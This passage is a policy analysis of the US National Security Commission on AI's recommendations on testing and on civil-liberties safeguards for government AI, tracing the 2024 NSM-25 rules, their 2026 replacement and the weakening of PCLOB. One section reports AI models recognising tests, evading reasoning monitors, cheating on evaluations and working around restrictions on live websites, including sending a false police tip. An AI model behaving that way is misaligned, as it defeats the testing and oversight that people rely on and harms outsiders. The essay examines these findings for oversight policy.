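The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2020) had asked for this before the draft appeared. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*, dated 30 September 2020, they wanted TEVV to cover unlikely failures with catastrophic results, such as mass casualties or a major escalation of a conflict. They were especially worried about several AI systems interacting in unanticipated ways. They also thought the Department of Defense should allow expedited reviews only in rare, specific circumstances.

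The commission met some of the three groups' requests. It called for more research on safety and for AI training across organizations, and it recommended a standing body of experts, although the groups had wanted semiannual briefings and public recordings and the commission proposed advice "as needed". Other requests fared less well:

- **Outside review of testing:** the groups suggested periodic reviews by GAO or the department's inspector general. The commission recommended audits and a review mechanism for high-risk systems, but the summary does not require an outside reviewer.
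- **Safety standards in procurement:** the commission gave responsible-AI leads a role in shaping procurement policy, without making the standards a condition of purchase.
- **Catastrophic failures:** the summary of Chapter 7 has no specific requirement to test for them.
- **Artificial general intelligence:** the groups wanted government forecasters to pay it particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". Chapter 7's summary does not mention it.

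In the commission's defense, it was writing about the systems that agencies had. Chapter 7 describes current AI as systems "such as those used for perception and classification", and in the draft NSCAI called some of them "narrow and brittle". Large language models existed by early 2021, but agencies did not yet depend on them. The commission also presented its practices as a minimum, so omitting a hazard did not mean agencies could ignore it. This defense is fair for general-purpose models but weaker for severe accidents, because a targeting system can cause one without being general-purpose, and the three groups had raised the problem five months before the final report.

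### Two findings from 2026

Test results support fielding a system only if it behaves in the field much as it did in the test. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document describing the model's tests and risks, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026).

Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of its test cases as tests and never fails those, but fails at a rate *f* whenever it does not recognize a test. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − *r*)*f*. If 300 trials without a failure bound that rate at 1%, they bound *f*, the failure rate in the field, only at 1%/(1 − *r*). That bound is 10% for a model that recognizes nine tests in ten, and there is no bound for a model that recognizes every test. Running more trials lowers the 1% but does not measure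 *r*.

This is a worst case, since a model may recognize a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's finding does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra would have behaved worse in real use. Testers could compare how the model behaves when its written reasoning mentions a test with how it behaves when it does not. But a model can recognize a test without writing that down, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

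AI systems can also distort scores by cheating. NIST reported that CAISI had studied how AI agents try to cheat on standardized evaluations to score higher. An agency relying on inflated scores could overestimate both what a system can do and how safely it will do it. Monitoring in the field becomes more important when tests are less informative, but it is a poor substitute for reliable tests where the first failure could be catastrophic.

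The other finding is that the tests themselves can cause harm. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

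These actions are useful evidence, because an agent that gets around restrictions in an evaluation may well do so once fielded. But the commission's approach of testing systems before fielding them depends on failed tests doing no harm outside the test. A truck detector run on stored images meets that condition, but an agent with live internet access can affect strangers before anyone has approved it for use.

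Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but makes the tests less like real use and may make them easier for a model to recognize as tests. An agency that needs evidence about live use will eventually have to run a trial with real connections. It would be safer to treat that trial as a limited deployment, with narrow permissions, live monitoring of the logs by a person, and an official who can stop it.

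## Overseeing government use of AI on people

Tests show an agency how often its software makes mistakes. The people affected by a mistake also need to find out about it, object, and have the record corrected. In Chapter 8, the commission proposed safeguards for these people.

### The dangers and the lines left open

Lawyers use the term "mosaic" for a profile that software pieces together from many small facts. One photograph of a license plate shows where a car was at one moment, but a year of them may show where the driver worships, whom they visit and who their doctor is. NSCAI thought mosaics could be very useful for identifying threats, but noted that they raise questions about how far a border or police search may go and who must authorize it.

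Private companies hold much of this information. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but it is uncertain how far that protection extends to data they have given to a phone company or an app. Removing names from the data only partly solves the problem because, as NSCAI pointed out in its January 2021 draft, an analyst can link such phone records with other data to identify the phone's owner.

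Officials also can't explain a recommendation to a judge or to the person affected if they can't trace how the software reached it. The software's conclusions may be biased too. The commission cited research in which several facial recognition systems were very accurate for white men but much less accurate for women and people of color.

The commissioners did not say when an agency needs a warrant to build a mosaic, and they left the rules on data from private companies to Congress and the courts. They called for "special caution" in domestic policing, including its use of facial recognition, but proposed neither a ban nor a pause, though both were under discussion at the time. Defense One (2021) reported that senators including Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey supported a moratorium on government use of the technology, while the Department of Homeland Security was planning to collect biometric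 data from all noncitizens passing through ports of entry.

The commissioners were more specific about border screening, where they said software should lead agents only to information they need and may lawfully see, and should not "impermissibly single out individuals" by characteristics such as race or religion. The word "impermissibly" means that existing law determines which kinds of singling out are allowed.

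### The safeguards

If DHS wanted software to screen arriving travelers, under the draft it would first assess the risks to the privacy, civil liberties and civil rights of "U.S. persons", a legal term that mainly covers citizens and permanent residents. It would reduce those risks where it could, for example by anonymizing data, and record the ones it accepted. It would also state which definition of fairness it was using, because definitions can conflict. For example, two groups may have the same false positive rate even though a smaller share of one group's flags are correct.

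A designated office in the agency would then review the software before anyone used it and keep checking it afterwards. Because that office belongs to the agency that wants the software, the commission also proposed independent testing centers, which a national laboratory or a university-affiliated research center could run. In the draft, outside testing was mandatory for high-stakes systems and voluntary for the rest. Another organization would set the threshold for high-stakes systems, so an agency could not avoid the test by calling its system low-stakes.

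The commission strengthened its proposal on public reporting in its final report. The draft had called for Congress to make DHS and the FBI publish a civil rights and civil liberties report on each new AI system or major update. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* (2021), the final version also covers the intelligence agencies and calls for both risk assessment reports and impact assessments. The president should act if Congress did not, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021). John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, which had sued the commission over its secrecy, called mandatory risk assessments one of the report's most important reforms, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021).

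People need a way to challenge the software once it is in use. The commission asked DHS and the FBI to check whether they told people when AI had contributed to a decision, whether those people knew how to seek redress, and whether an auditor could reconstruct a contested recommendation. It also asked the attorney general for guidance on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away a person's life, liberty or property.

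These protections have gaps. The guidance would cover only U.S. persons facing a loss of life or liberty, not of property. The commission's draft gives a refused visa as an example of an error that calls for redress, but most visa applicants are not U.S. persons, so neither the guidance nor the risk assessment would cover them.

### Why an accurate system needs redress

Suppose the software screens 1,000,000 travelers, of whom 100 are real threats. It detects 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless travelers.

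| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless travelers | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The software classifies 99.9% of travelers correctly, but only 99 of its roughly 1,099 flags are correct, or 9%. Harmless travelers outnumber threats by about 10,000 to one, so even a low error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. To make half the flags correct, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate tenfold, to about 0.01%.

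An officer who hears that the software is "99.9% accurate" may assume that a flagged traveler is almost certainly dangerous, when the odds are about ten to one against it. Most mistakes delay the traveler by a few minutes if the officer only asks more questions, but someone wrongly put on a no-fly list may lose a job or be kept from their family.

Mistakes can also repeat. If the software flags a traveler because their name and date of birth resemble a suspect's, it may flag them on every trip. Better average accuracy might not help this traveler, who needs an official able to correct the record.

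An average error rate can also hide bias. Suppose 100,000 of the travelers belong to a minority with a false positive rate of 0.5%. About 500 of them are wrongly flagged, as are about 500 of the other 900,000 travelers. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but a member of the minority is nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Redress can help the agency too, because each successful challenge identifies an error that monitoring may have missed. False alarms are also a security problem. Laperruque (2024), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned in written testimony that staff may not respond to a real threat with enough concern "amid the noise". But complaints don't reveal threats the software missed, since a dangerous traveler whom it cleared has no reason to complain.

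### The overseers

An agency's own staff would carry out most of these steps, so the commission also wanted to strengthen the bodies that check their work. The main one is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal board that reviews counterterrorism programs. In the draft, the commission wanted the board to examine AI systems in technical detail before agencies deployed them, and to have enough staff and money to do so.

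The draft recommendation covered AI used for national security. In the final report, according to Wiley Rein, the commission limited it to AI used for counterterrorism. The narrower scope matches the board's legal mandate but leaves out other uses, such as software that looks for foreign spies.

The commission wanted the civil rights and privacy officers at DHS to help decide which AI systems the department bought and used, and which data it used for machine learning. It also proposed a temporary task force, created by the president or Congress, to find gaps in the law and recommend reforms.

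### The critics and the commission's reply

An agency could follow all these procedures and still scan the faces of everyone at a protest. In its February 2021 letter on the draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy said it was disappointed that the commission had proposed no prohibitions on face surveillance and had left updating US law for "future work by others". The center wanted an independent agency for AI oversight, a data protection agency and a right to algorithmic transparency.

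In *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*, the center had also criticized the commission's interim recommendations for using words like "privacy" and "fairness" often but not turning them into specific measures. Chapter 8 largely answers that complaint but does not meet the demand for binding limits. Better accuracy would not satisfy every critic either, since EPIC (2024) told PCLOB that facial recognition should not be used for surveillance at all.

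Another objection, from civil liberties lawyers, is that secrecy can make redress worthless. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union make this argument in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (Just Security, 2024). People can't contest a decision unless they know about it and can see the evidence. In national security cases, the government rarely gives notice, much of the evidence is classified, and officials use secrecy to keep courts from reviewing it. Software that nobody can explain is another obstacle. 2024 White House guidance required agencies to tell people about some AI decisions and let them object, but it exempted national security systems.

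Patel and Toomey therefore wanted an outside overseer with access to classified material, and they thought PCLOB was too weak for the job. At the end of 2023, the board had 25 staff and identified only one of them as a technologist. Its budget for the year was $12.3 million, and the chair was its only full-time member. It had published eight reports on counterterrorism programs since its creation in 2007.

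The commissioners wanted to keep the tools available mainly because they might prevent an attack. In the draft, they wrote that machine analysis could "find and connect the dots before the next attack" where human analysts might miss the full picture. They also considered secrecy essential to some intelligence and police work. This is a serious argument, but the public can't easily check it. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told senators that the Brennan Center had found "scant publicly available evidence" that many of these tools work. Agencies may have better evidence that is classified, but the case for the tools would then depend on secret evidence, and that secrecy also makes the tools' mistakes hard to challenge.

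Commissioners and two PCLOB members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, wrote about the missing legal limits in *Caution ahead*, an opinion article in The Hill. They acknowledged that the government could buy the location histories of millions of people without a warrant and feed them into AI systems. They also acknowledged that PCLOB could review only counterterrorism efforts, although agencies would use AI for many other purposes. Their solution was the task force, which would consider independent oversight across the whole government and minimum requirements for biometric technology.

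The commission could reasonably leave difficult constitutional questions to a task force with more legal expertise, but only if someone then created it, and it appears that no one did. The nearest equivalent was a bipartisan House task force on AI, whose 2024 report raised privacy and civil rights concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Congressional AI report lays out regulatory roadmap, addresses privacy, civil rights issues*. The House task force studied AI policy in general and did not have the specific assignment the commission had proposed.

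### The 2024 rules

The government came closest to adopting the commission's safeguards in October 2024, when President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). Detailed rules came with it in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Unlike the commission, the White House drew some lines. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

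- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- infer a person's emotions, with exceptions such as supporting the health of consenting government staff
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry into the United States

Other uses were "high-impact" and required safeguards. If the traveler-screening software were part of a national security system, it would be in this group, because it labels people as threats to decide whether they may enter. The software could advise an officer but not make the final decision.

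| What the commission wanted | What the White House required in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment of each high-impact use, with an instruction not to use the AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks |
| Review by a designated office | An evaluation by someone not directly involved in development, "to the extent practicable" |
| Independent testing centers | No equivalent, since the evaluator could work for the same agency |
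| Published assessments | A yearly inventory for the president's national security adviser, and oversight reports that were public as far as secrecy allowed |
| Notice and redress | Notice and a possible appeal for federal personnel, with no such duty toward the public |
| Attorney General guidance on due process | Justice Department guidance on constitutional questions raised by intelligence agencies' use of AI |

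The last requirement comes from NSM-25 itself, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). It is unclear whether the Justice Department issued the guidance.

As the row on redress shows, a federal employee who lost a promotion partly because of AI was supposed to be told, while a traveler whom AI had labeled a terrorist was not. The White House told agencies to consider having officials handle complaints from the public, but people who never learn that AI was involved have little reason to complain. Agencies could also waive individual safeguards for up to a year at a time, and nobody could enforce the rules in court.

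### The 2026 replacement

President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military dangerously dependent on single vendors.

NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. These rules protect less than the Biden White House's 2024 prohibitions did. The ban on unlawful surveillance repeats existing law, whereas the 2024 prohibitions also ruled out some uses, such as inferring religion from a face, whether or not a particular use was lawful.

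Trump ordered officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. That policy could restore some of the safeguards, but it is unclear whether officials have issued it. Trump also asked for standard testing methods and a plan that should include an AI test range. The independent center that the commission wanted does not appear to exist. A test range could improve the evidence on whether systems work, but it would be that center only if someone outside the agencies ran it.

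EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies now had only general commitments in place of concrete instructions. It was also concerned that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, were more favorable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change", particularly in the emphasis on human responsibility, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, approved of combining faster adoption with testing and accountability. Nguyen thought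 Congress should write the surveillance limits into law, since the executive branch should not decide alone what counts as unlawful. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) read NSPM-11 as a move toward caution compared with Trump's first months back in office.

Horowitz is probably right about military command, where both presidents held human commanders responsible. EPIC has the better argument about people whom the government screens or watches. The 2024 rules specified which uses an official had to refuse and what to check before approving the others, but NSPM-11 leaves most of that to a later policy.

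### The overseers since 2025

The commission had wanted PCLOB to grow, but in January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, including Felten and LeBlanc, who had written the article with the commissioners. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), Felten and LeBlanc received emails on 21 January asking them to resign within two days, and lost their positions when they did not. The board was left with one member. LeBlanc told Hendrix in an interview, in *Watching the Watchers*, that it needs at least three to conduct business as a board.

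Felten and LeBlanc sued. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removals were illegal and ordered their reinstatement, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The government appealed, and in July the D.C. Circuit (2025) ruled against restoring them during the appeal. Felten and LeBlanc had argued that the board could not carry out its legal duties without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had still let those removals stand for the time being. They also found that wrongly shielding the president's appointees from presidential oversight would harm the public.

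The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* lists the case as ongoing. The dispute bears on the board's independence as well as its staffing. Even if the board regains its quorum, a president who can remove members at will can remove those who criticize a program.

The DHS civil rights office also lost capacity in March 2025, when the department made deep cuts to its oversight staff. There is little public evidence of what role the remaining civil rights and privacy staff play in approving AI systems.
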